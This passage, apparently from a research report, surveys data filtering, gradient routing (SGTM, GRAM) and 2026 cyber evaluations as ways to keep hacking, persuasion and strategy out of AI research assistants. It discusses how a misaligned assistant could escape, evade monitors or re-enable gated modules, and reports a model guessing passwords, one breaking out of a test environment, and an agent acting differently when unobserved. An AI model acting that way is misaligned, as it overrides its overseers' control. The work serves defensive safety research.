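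Rathi and Radford found that, after some training on refusals, models whose medical tokens had been blanked out refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many others. They could apparently distinguish unfamiliar subjects from familiar ones, but they struggled to distinguish neurology from infectious disease, since both were unfamiliar. An assistant filtered in this way might learn to refuse security questions in general without being able to distinguish defensive ones from offensive ones.

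Token filtering was less effective when the classifier made mistakes. A lower threshold could make up for a poor classifier, but it would also filter out more harmless text. Gradient routing, which confines a subject to one part of the network, may handle mislabelled data better.

### Training against the subject

Filtering discards the documents that best represent the unwanted subject, but *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) uses some of them as negative examples. Glarou and Jaggi first removed the most medical fifth of their training data. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the rest, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They call this suppression, although it aims to stop the knowledge from forming rather than to hide it.

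Like Rathi and Radford, they used medical text as a stand-in for hazardous material. They measured how many tokens of medical articles an attacker would need to make each model predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Model with 113 million parameters | Model with 1.03 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
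| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| DETER | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

In the larger model, DETER required more than 20 times as much retraining as document filtering alone. Its advantage grew with every increase in model size, which is encouraging for its use on much bigger models. Performance on biology also fell, but much less than on medicine.

These are still very small amounts of retraining. At the usual rate of about three words for every four tokens, document filtering delayed the attacker by about one book's worth of text, and DETER by about twenty books' worth. Glarou and Jaggi point out that 2.09 million tokens is 0.010% of the model's pretraining data. They also tracked the models' scores on medical exam questions during a longer attack. The token-filtered model started with more medical ability than the DETER model but ended up doing no better, so the extra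 resistance may depend on what one measures.

Classifier errors also do more harm when a model is trained against a subject. If an ordinary filter mistakes a harmless document for a hazardous one, the model doesn't learn from it, but DETER may train the model to do worse on the document's content. For a research assistant, a guide to securing test environments would be easy to misclassify.

### Skills that ordinary text teaches

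These experiments all removed scientific or medical knowledge, but filtering has worked less well against bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found that these models were not consistently harder to retrain into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't require such knowledge.

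Hacking is partly like biology, because detailed descriptions of exploits make up a small and fairly recognisable part of the web, and a filter could find most of them. Persuasion is harder to filter because it appears in novels, advertisements, court judgments and scientific papers. Strategy is just as widespread, and much of it is found in history and in ordinary advice on planning a project. A filter strict enough to keep a model from learning either skill would also remove much of the text that makes the model useful.

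Even when the aim is to remove knowledge, a classifier that looks for a subject may miss some of the text that teaches it. Rathi and Radford note that some passages improve a model's ability in a subject without mentioning it. For example, training material on checking proofs and solving puzzles, which makes an assistant better at experiments, could also improve its planning, and a filter based on a list of strategic terms would miss it.

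### An assistant that can look things up

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous biology papers. The questions were hard for a non-expert without the abstract but easy with it. The filtered models answered well when they were given the abstract.

Circuit breaking reduced this problem because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Models with both protections resisted answering even when given the abstract. None of the models resisted an attacker who both retrained them and supplied the abstract.

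Circuit breaking would make a research assistant less useful, because an assistant that cannot use security papers cannot summarise one for its users or check whether an experiment's test environment has a known flaw. Filtering alone leaves the assistant able to use papers it is given. O'Brien and colleagues see this as an advantage, since a company could train a model without the hazardous knowledge and then give it access to a database of that knowledge only when it is working for trusted users. An alignment laboratory could similarly let its assistant read about software vulnerabilities for one project while recording what it opened. This would fail if the assistant could keep notes on what it read and use them later.

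O'Brien and colleagues also argue that giving a model a search tool adds little to the danger from a malicious person, who could use the same tool directly. This is less reassuring when the model itself is the adversary, because a misaligned assistant with internet access would have both the tool and a reason to use it.

It is still unclear how much a model could learn this way. The biology test measured only the copying of facts from abstracts, which is much easier than learning to break into computers from manuals. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were also far weaker than a current research assistant, which can read at length, try things out and correct its mistakes.

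### Working out what the filter removed

Barez and colleagues warn that a model could rebuild some skills from the harmless knowledge it kept, without any outside source. They distinguish knowledge, which is often a specific fact or pattern, from capabilities, which arise when a model combines many pieces of knowledge from different fields. A filter can remove the facts about a particular exploit, but it has to leave in the programming knowledge that an assistant needs to run experiments.

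Barez and colleagues made their argument about unlearning and did not test it experimentally, but it applies equally to a filtered model, which keeps the same harmless knowledge. They want models tested over long periods of use, because a check right after removal would miss a skill that the model rebuilds gradually.

Models can also draw conclusions during training, without writing anything down. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance and direction between known cities and a city identified only by a code, such as "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and no statement named the coded city's country. When the researchers later asked what City 50337 was, with none of the statements in the prompt, the model could answer "Paris". It could also pick out which food people commonly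 eat there. Across five such cities, it gave the right name 56% of the time.

The same model did much worse when it had up to 200 of the statements in its prompt and had to answer immediately, so it had probably worked out the city while training on the statements rather than while answering the question. In other tests, models inferred simple mathematical functions from examples of their inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted.

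A model that had already pieced together dangerous information in training could use it without any visible reasoning. This is a problem for Roger's hope that monitors will notice a model rediscovering such information.

Treutlein and colleagues doubted that the models of 2024 could infer deleted facts about realistic hazards, which would require much more complex reasoning. Their models had about 5,000 clues for each city, in a dataset built for the purpose, and were unreliable on harder tasks. In a real collection, the clues to a deleted fact would be scattered among millions of irrelevant documents. Stronger models may need fewer clues. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 suggests this, but those are only two models, and their designs are not public. A developer could test for such inference by questioning a filtered model about the excluded subject before giving it any tools or documents.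 Correct answers would be a warning, but they might also come from documents that the filter had missed.

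## Training a model so that a skill sits in a removable part

A data filter either removes useful text or lets hazardous text through, depending on how strict it is. Filtering also produces only one model per pretraining run. Gradient routing could avoid both problems. It trains the model on the hazardous text but confines what the model learns from that text to one part of the network, which developers can later delete to get a second model.

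### The masked update

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if the weight changed. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed multiplying gradients by a mask that depends on the example. In its simplest form, the update is:

$$\theta_j \leftarrow \theta_j - \eta \; m_j(x) \; \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_j}$$

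Here $\theta_j$ is one weight, $\eta$ is the step size, and $L(x)$ is the loss on example $x$. The mask $m_j(x)$ is 1 if the example may change the weight and 0 otherwise. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses the whole network to make predictions.

A toy network has three weights, $g$, $s$ and $b$. It predicts $g$ for ordinary text and $s + b$ for hazardous text, where $s$ belongs to the shared network and $b$ to the removable block. The right answer is always 1, every weight starts at 0, and the loss is half the squared error. With a step size of 0.5, each weight that an example is allowed to change moves by half the remaining error.

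An ordinary example changes only $g$. Without a mask, the first hazardous example would raise both $s$ and $b$ to 0.5. The prediction would then be correct, but deleting $b$ would only lower the prediction to 0.5, so half of the skill would remain. If the mask blocks changes to $s$, two hazardous examples raise $b$ to 0.5 and then 0.75, and deleting $b$ returns the prediction to 0 without affecting $g$.

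### Hazardous text without a label

Suppose the classifier misses the third hazardous example, so no mask applies to it.

| | $s$ | $b$ | Prediction | Prediction after deleting $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two labelled examples | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |
| After one unlabelled example | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 | 0.125 |

The block had already brought the prediction close to 1, so the missed example barely changed the shared weight. In a filtered model without a block, the same example would raise $s$ to 0.5, and each further missed example would bring it closer to 1. In the routed network, further missed examples change nothing because no error is left to correct.

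Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing some of the data creates features in the block that also help with related data. The model uses those features whenever they are relevant, which reduces its errors, so training does less to teach the rest of the network the same thing.

One experiment routed only the word "California" to a single position in a language model's activations. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento". Another experiment used children's stories and treated every story that mentioned a forest, a tree or woodland as hazardous. When only some of these stories were labelled, deleting the block removed more of the subject than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories.

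Routing showed two weaknesses in the same experiment. Performance on the other stories fell as the amount of routed data grew. When every forest story had a label, filtering resisted retraining best, and routing did only about as well as RMU after a correction for the general damage it caused.

### SGTM

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a less disruptive version of the method, called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). The original method blocks the error signal partway back through the network, which also distorts what earlier layers learn. On text labelled harmful, SGTM calculates every gradient normally, then sets those of the shared weights to zero just before the update. On text confidently labelled harmless, it switches off the removable block so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can update all the weights.

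Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, and tried to remove the Spanish. The removable block contained only one of 32 attention heads (units that carry information between tokens) and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories, and SGTM removed more Spanish than filtering did at every unlabelled share they tried. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the shared weights were trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without a mask, but learned only about as much from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens (0.7% as many). This leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

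They also found direct evidence of absorption. When they gave a trained model Spanish text without applying any mask, the block's weights changed much more, in relative terms, than the shared weights did.

In the second test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, a subject that made up 3.7% of the text. The labels came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier, so they contained real errors. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which discarded only biology articles, and a strict filter, which also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each change in performance as a share of the computing power used to train an unfiltered model.

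| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% lost | 7% lost | 10% gained |
| Strict filter | About 95% lost | 67% lost | 15% gained |
| SGTM | 99% lost | 38% lost | 5% lost |

The filtered models gained general knowledge because their training used the freed computing power on other articles. SGTM trained on all the text and still lost 5% (Shilov and colleagues also give this figure as 6%). The 38% loss in neighbouring subjects could matter more for a research assistant. If removing a cyber block caused a similar loss in systems programming, the assistant would be worse at building the environments in which experiments run.

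Retraining took 350 steps to restore the SGTM model's biology knowledge, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method. Filtering was about as durable as SGTM, with 325 steps for the weakly filtered model and 350 for the strictly filtered one. SGTM is therefore most useful where good labels are scarce. A developer who can label nearly all the hazardous text gets similar durability from filtering, with less loss of general performance.

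### GRAM

Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, extended the idea to several removable parts. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, added groups of extra neurons to every layer, with one group, or module, for each hazardous subject. They named the method GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. The output of a layer is:

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

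$E_1$ is the core, which is always on, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Setting $m_i$ to 0 switches a module off. With four modules, one training run gives $2^4 = 16$ configurations, which would take 16 runs with filtering.

GRAM doesn't isolate the subjects completely. In the main experiment, hazardous text always changed the module for its subject, but it also changed the core about half the time. In trials on children's stories, letting text on the subjects to be removed change the core more often improved performance on everything, including those subjects. Developers therefore have to choose how much performance to give up for a cleaner separation.

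In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and code, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. They measured performance by the compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an ordinary model needed to predict text equally well, so a model with a ratio of 0.5 predicts text as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training.

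With modules switched off, GRAM averaged 0.54 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.53 for filtering. Retraining on about half a million tokens from each subject raised these scores to 0.63 and 0.58. Roland and colleagues also tried an unlearning method, which started lower, at 0.46, but rose to 0.91 after retraining. GRAM came close to filtering and withstood retraining far better than unlearning did. It scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, at 0.96 compared with 0.99.

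They then withheld half of the labels. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects and filtering scored 0.85, because the filtered model had learned from all the unlabelled hazardous text. But retraining closed much of the gap, raising GRAM to 0.76 while filtering stayed at 0.85. Real labelling errors may also be harder to handle than these. Roland and colleagues dropped labels regardless of content, whereas a classifier is most likely to miss documents that look unlike its training examples, such as an exploit hidden in an ordinary bug report. They list such non-random errors among the problems they want to study.

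### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's ratio on the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest. When measured after retraining, it fell from 1.09 to 0.45 across the same sizes. The researchers expect larger models to show a wider gap because their ability in a subject depends more on text about that subject and less on general patterns of language.

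The second trend is less reassuring than it looks, because every model was retrained on the same half a million tokens. That was about 20 per cent of the smallest model's original training text on each subject, but about 0.2 per cent of the largest model's. An attacker, or a laboratory training its assistant on security research, could use much more. The ratio is also relative to an ordinary model of the same size, and Roland and colleagues acknowledge that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

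Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. Nobody has tested GRAM at the scale of a frontier model, and the experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can do a real task. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is unsure whether it ever will.

### How well cyber skill separates

Of the three skills, cyber offence is the easiest to both filter and route, but GRAM removed it less completely than any other subject. The table gives compute ratios for the 800-million-parameter model in two configurations.

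| Text | Only the virology module on | All four modules on |
|---|---|---|
| General | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Virology | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Nuclear physics | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Lisp code | 0.07 | 0.84 |

With its cyber module off, the model still predicted security papers as well as an ordinary model does after three quarters of its training. The routing probably didn't cause this. Roland and colleagues also trained a core model on filtered data and added a small adapter for each subject. With only the virology adapter on, that model scored 0.72 on cybersecurity, although its core wasn't trained on the security papers. Ordinary text and code apparently provide most of what a model needs to predict those papers.

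The cyber text consisted of academic papers on security, networking and operating systems. Much of predicting such a paper is predicting academic English, which a model could do well without being able to write an exploit, so this result doesn't mean that the model kept three quarters of its hacking skill. A module trained on working exploits might separate more cleanly, as Lisp did, or less cleanly, because exploits are made of ordinary code. To test this, researchers would need a model large enough to hack, and would have to measure its success at real attacks with the module on and off.

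### Persuasion and strategy as training data

All of these language-model experiments sorted text by its language, its subject or the words it contained. These labels do not identify persuasion or strategy, for the same reason that those skills are hard to filter out. Cloud and colleagues say that choosing which data to route is an open problem when the target is a broad capability.

A developer could label text that is plainly about persuasion, such as sales manuals, negotiation guides and propaganda, and hope that the block also absorbs the persuasion in unlabelled text. If it absorbed too little, the rest of the network would still learn to persuade. Deleting a block that had absorbed too much could also damage the assistant's ability to explain a result to a confused reader. The California experiment suggests that a block can absorb much more than its labels cover, and developers would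 have little control over what else it absorbed.

Shilov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test, this time removing articles on "Military and Warfare", and got results similar to those for biology. This was the closest any of these experiments came to strategy. But predicting an encyclopedia article about a siege requires knowing about the siege, and a model could lose that knowledge and still plan well against an opponent.

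Developers could instead route updates according to what the model does. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a simple agent to walk around a small grid containing two goals, a diamond and a ghost. The agent's network had one part for each goal. Whenever the overseer could see which goal the agent had reached, the update changed only that goal's part and the switch that chooses between the parts. After training, the researchers used only the diamond part, and the agent headed for diamonds. With labels on 5% of attempts, this worked about as well as other methods with six times as many labels. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when the overseer could see the outcome and to seek it out otherwise.

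To isolate persuasion, a laboratory might have its assistant defend experiments to a simulated reviewer. Judges would check a small share of the attempts, and training on any approval won by flattery or misdirection would change only the removable part. This method suits persuasion better than sorting documents does, but the judges would have to recognise manipulation, which is hardest to spot when it is skilful.

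Routing by behaviour also might not remove the ability. The part of the network trained on honest argument would also learn what reviewers believe and which objections they raise, and further training could turn that knowledge to manipulation. Deleting the other part would then suppress manipulation without removing the ability. Strategic reasoning has the same problem, since an assistant that predicts how a deceptive model would behave in a test is practising the skill it would need to deceive.

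### Two assistants from one training run

With GRAM, a laboratory could switch the cyber module on for an assistant that looks for flaws in its test environments, and leave it out of the assistants that write and run ordinary experiments. This would give Roger his separate variants for different jobs without the cost of a pretraining run for each, which is GRAM's main attraction for a laboratory that needs both kinds of assistant.

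The version that keeps the skill has to be good at it, and SGTM did poorly on this. With its standard settings, the Wikipedia model was poor at biology even before the deletion, as if it had lost 85% of its training compute. Looser masking reduced that loss to 30%, and deletion still raised it to 88%. GRAM did better, averaging 0.97 on the subjects it kept.

An absent module is either removed or only gated, depending on where the laboratory keeps it. If one server holds every module and a setting turns them on for approved users, the skill is still in the weights, and an assistant that gained control of the server could change the setting. If the laboratory deletes the module from the assistant's copy, the assistant would have to find and steal the complete version without the help of the hacking skill. Keeping separate copies takes some extra storage and is somewhat less convenient, but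 it protects much better against a misaligned assistant.

Modules could also help with monitoring. Cloud and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a module activates to detect when a model is using the skill inside it. The activations would then provide a record of when an assistant with permission to hack did so, as long as the skill was confined to the module.

Roland and colleagues don't know whether later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would preserve the separation or wear it away.

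In the online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models can keep learning or work out missing knowledge again. The reply was that a model without the virology module might have to read millions of tokens of virology to regain that knowledge, and that a developer running the model on its own servers could notice and intervene. This defence is weaker for an alignment assistant whose job includes reading security papers.

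## Can a model code well and hack badly?

The models in the GRAM experiments were too small to hack, so Roland and colleagues could measure only how well the models predicted the text of security papers. In 2026 several companies withheld cyber training from models that can attack real software. The companies' results are the best evidence so far on whether an assistant could write and debug the code that research requires and still be a poor hacker.

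The earliest case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, was discouraging. The model could find previously unknown vulnerabilities and link several exploits into a single attack. Anthropic says these abilities emerged from general improvements in the model, not from training aimed at hacking.

The following week Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 and said that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber skill, that is, to lower it more than other skills. Opus 4.7 was worse at hacking than Mythos Preview, but it was also less capable in general, so comparing the two doesn't show whether those efforts worked. Anthropic didn't rely on them alone and also gave the model safeguards that block dangerous cyber requests.

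### From a crash to a working attack

To attack a program, a hacker usually starts by finding a flaw, such as one that lets an input make the program write outside its allotted memory. Such an input often just crashes the program. To take control of the program, the hacker has to choose what it writes and where, and then make it run instructions the hacker chooses. Modern software has defences against this, such as keeping its data at unpredictable addresses. Ordinary programmers look for flaws whenever they debug, but they rarely need to exploit one.

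Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In the model's system card, Anthropic states that it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvements. It switched off the model's safeguards and ran several tests:

- OSS-Fuzz covers about 830 places where a tester can feed input into open-source software. The model gets no clues about where the flaws are. It scores 0.2 for a crash and up to 1 for a hijack, in which it controls what the program does next.
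- The Firefox test again starts from known crashes and asks for working exploits.
- ExploitBench does much the same with 41 known vulnerabilities in Chrome's engine, and gives credit for 16 separate steps along the way.
- CyScenarioBench asks for whole attacks on simulated networks, which have defensive monitoring and simulated employees.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
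| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% of targets | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz, complete hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox, at least partial control | 68.8% of attempts | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox, working exploits | 8.8% of attempts | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench, attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at causing crashes, but it produced less than a third as many complete hijacks. The hijack counts are small, though, and even Mythos 5 completely hijacked fewer than 2% of the targets. The Firefox test is firmer evidence because each model made 250 attempts. Mythos 5 gained at least partial control in 225 attempts and produced a working exploit in 221 of those (98%). Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 218 but produced a working exploit in only 131 of those (60%).

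SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* presents Opus 5's weaker ability to exploit bugs as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training. The system card makes a weaker claim, and it does not compare Opus 5 with a version that had cyber training. Leaving hacking tasks out of training also does not remove what a model learns about hacking from other training.

### Is exploitation a separate skill?

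A model can get better at exploiting software flaws, as well as finding them, without special training. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, but it wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8 and about 50 times as many Chrome exploits.

Exploitation may be a longer version of the same work, in which case Shulman's point about mistakes in long chains of steps applies. If an exploit takes ten steps, a model that gets each one right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of its attempts, while one that is right 99.8% of the time will finish about 98%. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 finished their Firefox exploits at roughly those rates. A small difference in general reliability could produce the whole gap, even if neither model has a special talent for exploits.

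If that were the full explanation, Opus 5 should also fall behind Mythos 5 on other long and difficult programming tasks. The results of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill are mixed. In one test, the model has to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from already optimised code. Opus 5 made training 14 times faster and Mythos 5 made it 8 times faster. Opus 5 was also slightly better at speeding up kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. Mythos 5 was better at writing a compiler for a new programming language. Its compiler passed 85% of the complex tests, compared with 81% for Opus 5's.

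Anthropic judges the two models comparable at AI research overall, but Opus 5 is noticeably worse at building exploits. For a laboratory that wants a research assistant, this is the most encouraging result in the card. It suggests that exploitation depends partly on something AI research does not require.

The cause of Mythos 5's lead is unclear. Extra cyber training could explain it, but Mythos Preview became strong at writing exploits without targeted training, so the lead might instead come from Mythos 5's size or some other difference in how Anthropic built it. Comparing two models cannot separate these causes.

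### Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without cyber data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI came closer to a controlled experiment when it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on later training. That training included reinforcement learning across hundreds of subjects.

As the company scaled up this training, the model got better at finding vulnerabilities. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, according to kv.by's *Moonshot AI выпустила ИИ-модель Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The company had apparently not planned to build a cyber model. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that it removed the security material from both mid-training, a stage between pretraining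 and fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding tasks. Moonshot intended to publish the weights and told reporters it did not want the weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express.

Moonshot then gave its internal cyber test to the filtered model and to a similar unfiltered one. The test uses recently discovered vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), Node.js (which runs JavaScript on servers) and JavaScriptCore (the JavaScript engine in Apple's Safari browser).

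| Model | Problems solved | Problems failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, filtered | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | 90.5% | 9.5% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate, but the filtered model still solved about nine tenths as many problems as the unfiltered one. The comparison with K3 is more informative. The new training raised the score over K3's by 57 percentage points without filtering and by 48 with it, so about five sixths of the improvement remained without the cyber data.

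Even the small effect of filtering is uncertain. Every score Moonshot published for this test, including those of two rival models, is a multiple of 1/21, so the test may contain only 21 problems. If so, the unfiltered model solved 19 and the filtered one 17, a difference that could easily be luck. The Indian Express noted that nobody had independently verified the results.

The filter was also applied too late to remove what the model had learned about hacking in its original pretraining, and it may have missed ordinary coding tasks that teach some of the same skills, such as tracking down memory errors. Filtering all the data might have had a larger effect. O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology from the start of training, which brought their models down to about chance on the harder of their tests, but biology overlaps much less than hacking does with what a coding model has to know.

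### The filtered model against its rivals

Outside benchmarks allow a rough check on whether K3.1 Pro is worse at hacking than its coding ability would suggest. Moonshot's own results, reproduced in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, compare it with several competitors. ExploitGym is a larger test of turning known vulnerabilities into exploits.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GLM-5.3 |
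|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding) | 65.7 | 58.2 | 66.4 | 41.8 |
| DeepSWE (coding) | 75.5 | 74.1 | 74.2 | 66.9 |
| Program Bench (coding) | 31.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 19.0 |
| ExploitBench (cyber) | 74.7 | 100 | 91.0 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym (cyber) | 20.7 | 42.4 | 34.5 | 15.0 |

K3.1 Pro codes about as well as the two American models, or better, on Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, and is clearly behind them at writing exploits on the two cyber tests. Taken alone, these results suggest that the filter worked well. But K3.1 Pro is also far behind on Program Bench, and a cyber filter is unlikely to explain that. Some of its weakness at exploits may be a weakness at difficult programming in general.

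The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), and delayed publishing its weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. K3.1 Pro still beat it on both cyber tests and on Moonshot's internal test, where GLM-5.3 scored 57.1%. The model that was better at coding was thus also better at hacking, even without the extra cyber data.

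K3.1 Pro also scored much higher on ExploitBench than its predecessor, K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that British and American government testers gave K3 a score of 32.2% in July, and that it did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 vulnerabilities. Moonshot's figure for the filtered K3.1 Pro is more than twice as high. The two sets of testers may have used different settings, but the improvement is consistent with Moonshot's internal test. General training made the model much better at writing exploits even after Moonshot had removed the material on exploits.

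Moonshot has since published the filtered weights on Hugging Face, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), so outsiders can test that model. They would also need the unfiltered version to repeat the comparison. The most informative experiment would train two copies of one large model from scratch, one with cyber data and one without, and test both on several hundred security problems and on equally difficult programming problems unrelated to security.

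### Keeping only the defensive material

In November 2026 the Chinese technology company Tencent tried to give a model defensive cyber skills without offensive ones. It trained the model, Hy4, on defensive security content about finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and filtered out content on exploit development, penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions from its finished form), according to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*.

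This division would suit a research assistant, which could look for flaws in its experiment environment without having practised exploiting them. Anthropic draws a similar line in its safeguards for Opus 5, which let any user search source code for vulnerabilities but block searches of compiled programs, because defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't.

Withholding reverse engineering skills may do less to stop a misaligned assistant than to stop a criminal attacking a company's private software. Much of the software that laboratories use to confine experiments is open source, so the assistant could read the code that confines it.

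UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* reports that Tencent's internal teams found no significant concerns about Hy4's ability to help with cyberattacks in the areas they tested, and that the company planned to release the weights and technical documentation within days. Tencent's own assessment is weaker evidence than Moonshot's flawed comparison. Hy4 might be bad at hacking because of the filtering or because it is a less capable model, and only a comparison with a version trained on the excluded material could show which.

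The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson quote Xiaojian Li, the founder of an AI safety company, who considers this kind of filtering a good balance between cost and effectiveness but "not perfect". He is concerned with criminals who download a model, and making their attacks somewhat less reliable may be worth the trouble. An assistant that tries to escape is harder to guard against this way, because it needs to succeed only once.

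### Attacks that need no new exploit

Writing an exploit for a modern browser is among the hardest tasks in hacking, and many real attacks do not involve one. Intruders often get in through outdated software, configuration errors or reused passwords. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks with weaknesses like these and tested early versions of Opus 5 on three of these networks.

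Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 in simulated attacks, despite being worse at exploits. It completed an attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any model before it. On average, though, it completed fewer steps there than Mythos 5. It did not complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system. AISI concluded that Opus 5 could attack a small, weakly secured company network once it had a foothold inside.

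A research assistant already has such a foothold because it works on its laboratory's machines. These tests may therefore matter more than the browser exploits for assessing the threat of escape, and they show no benefit from the lack of targeted cyber training. However, AISI's networks had no human defenders, so a laboratory whose staff monitor its network would be harder to attack.

Two incidents show how little exploit skill a model may need. During a pilot inside Anthropic, an intermediate version of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. No data filter aimed at exploit development would remove the idea of guessing a password. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3, which could not produce one complete exploit on ExploitBench, broke out of an AISI test environment. It did not go on to attack other companies' websites.

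### Hacking as research

AISI's Zero Energy test is the hardest case for separating coding skill from hacking skill. It simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. AISI built the network with a security firm's help, tried to secure it properly, and did not deliberately leave a way in. It told the models to gain administrative control of the research systems and gave them no further guidance.

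Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that two general-purpose OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and cost $168. AISI's technical report describes the successful models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, combining what they learned across systems, and building or repairing their own tools.

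An alignment research assistant could be asked to do the same work on a different target. This is also close to what Yudkowsky predicted, since the model broke the network by investigating an unfamiliar system until it worked out how to do so. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier tests, so it may appear only in stronger models, including those that laboratories would most like to use for research.

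The test has limits. A mistake in the network's router gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended, some of Windows' usual protections were off, and nobody was watching for intruders. OpenAI may also have trained these "general-purpose" models on security tasks. A model trained on carefully filtered data might lack some of the knowledge they used about network protocols and the inner workings of operating systems. It would have to work that out or look it up, which overseers might notice.

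Finding flaws in source code and moving through a badly secured network seem to come with general skill at programming and using a computer, and no developer has yet shown that withholding cyber training prevents either. Reliably exploiting well-defended software is the hacking skill that is easiest to separate from general coding ability. Opus 5 was worse at it than a model of similar research ability, and Moonshot's filter may have reduced it a little. But general improvements also raise this skill quickly. One Opus model produced 2 Chrome exploits and the next produced 99. A laboratory that withholds cyber training can probably expect its assistant to write exploits less reliably than it otherwise would, but should not assume the assistant will be unable to hack.

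## Do removed skills return when the assistant is trained on research?

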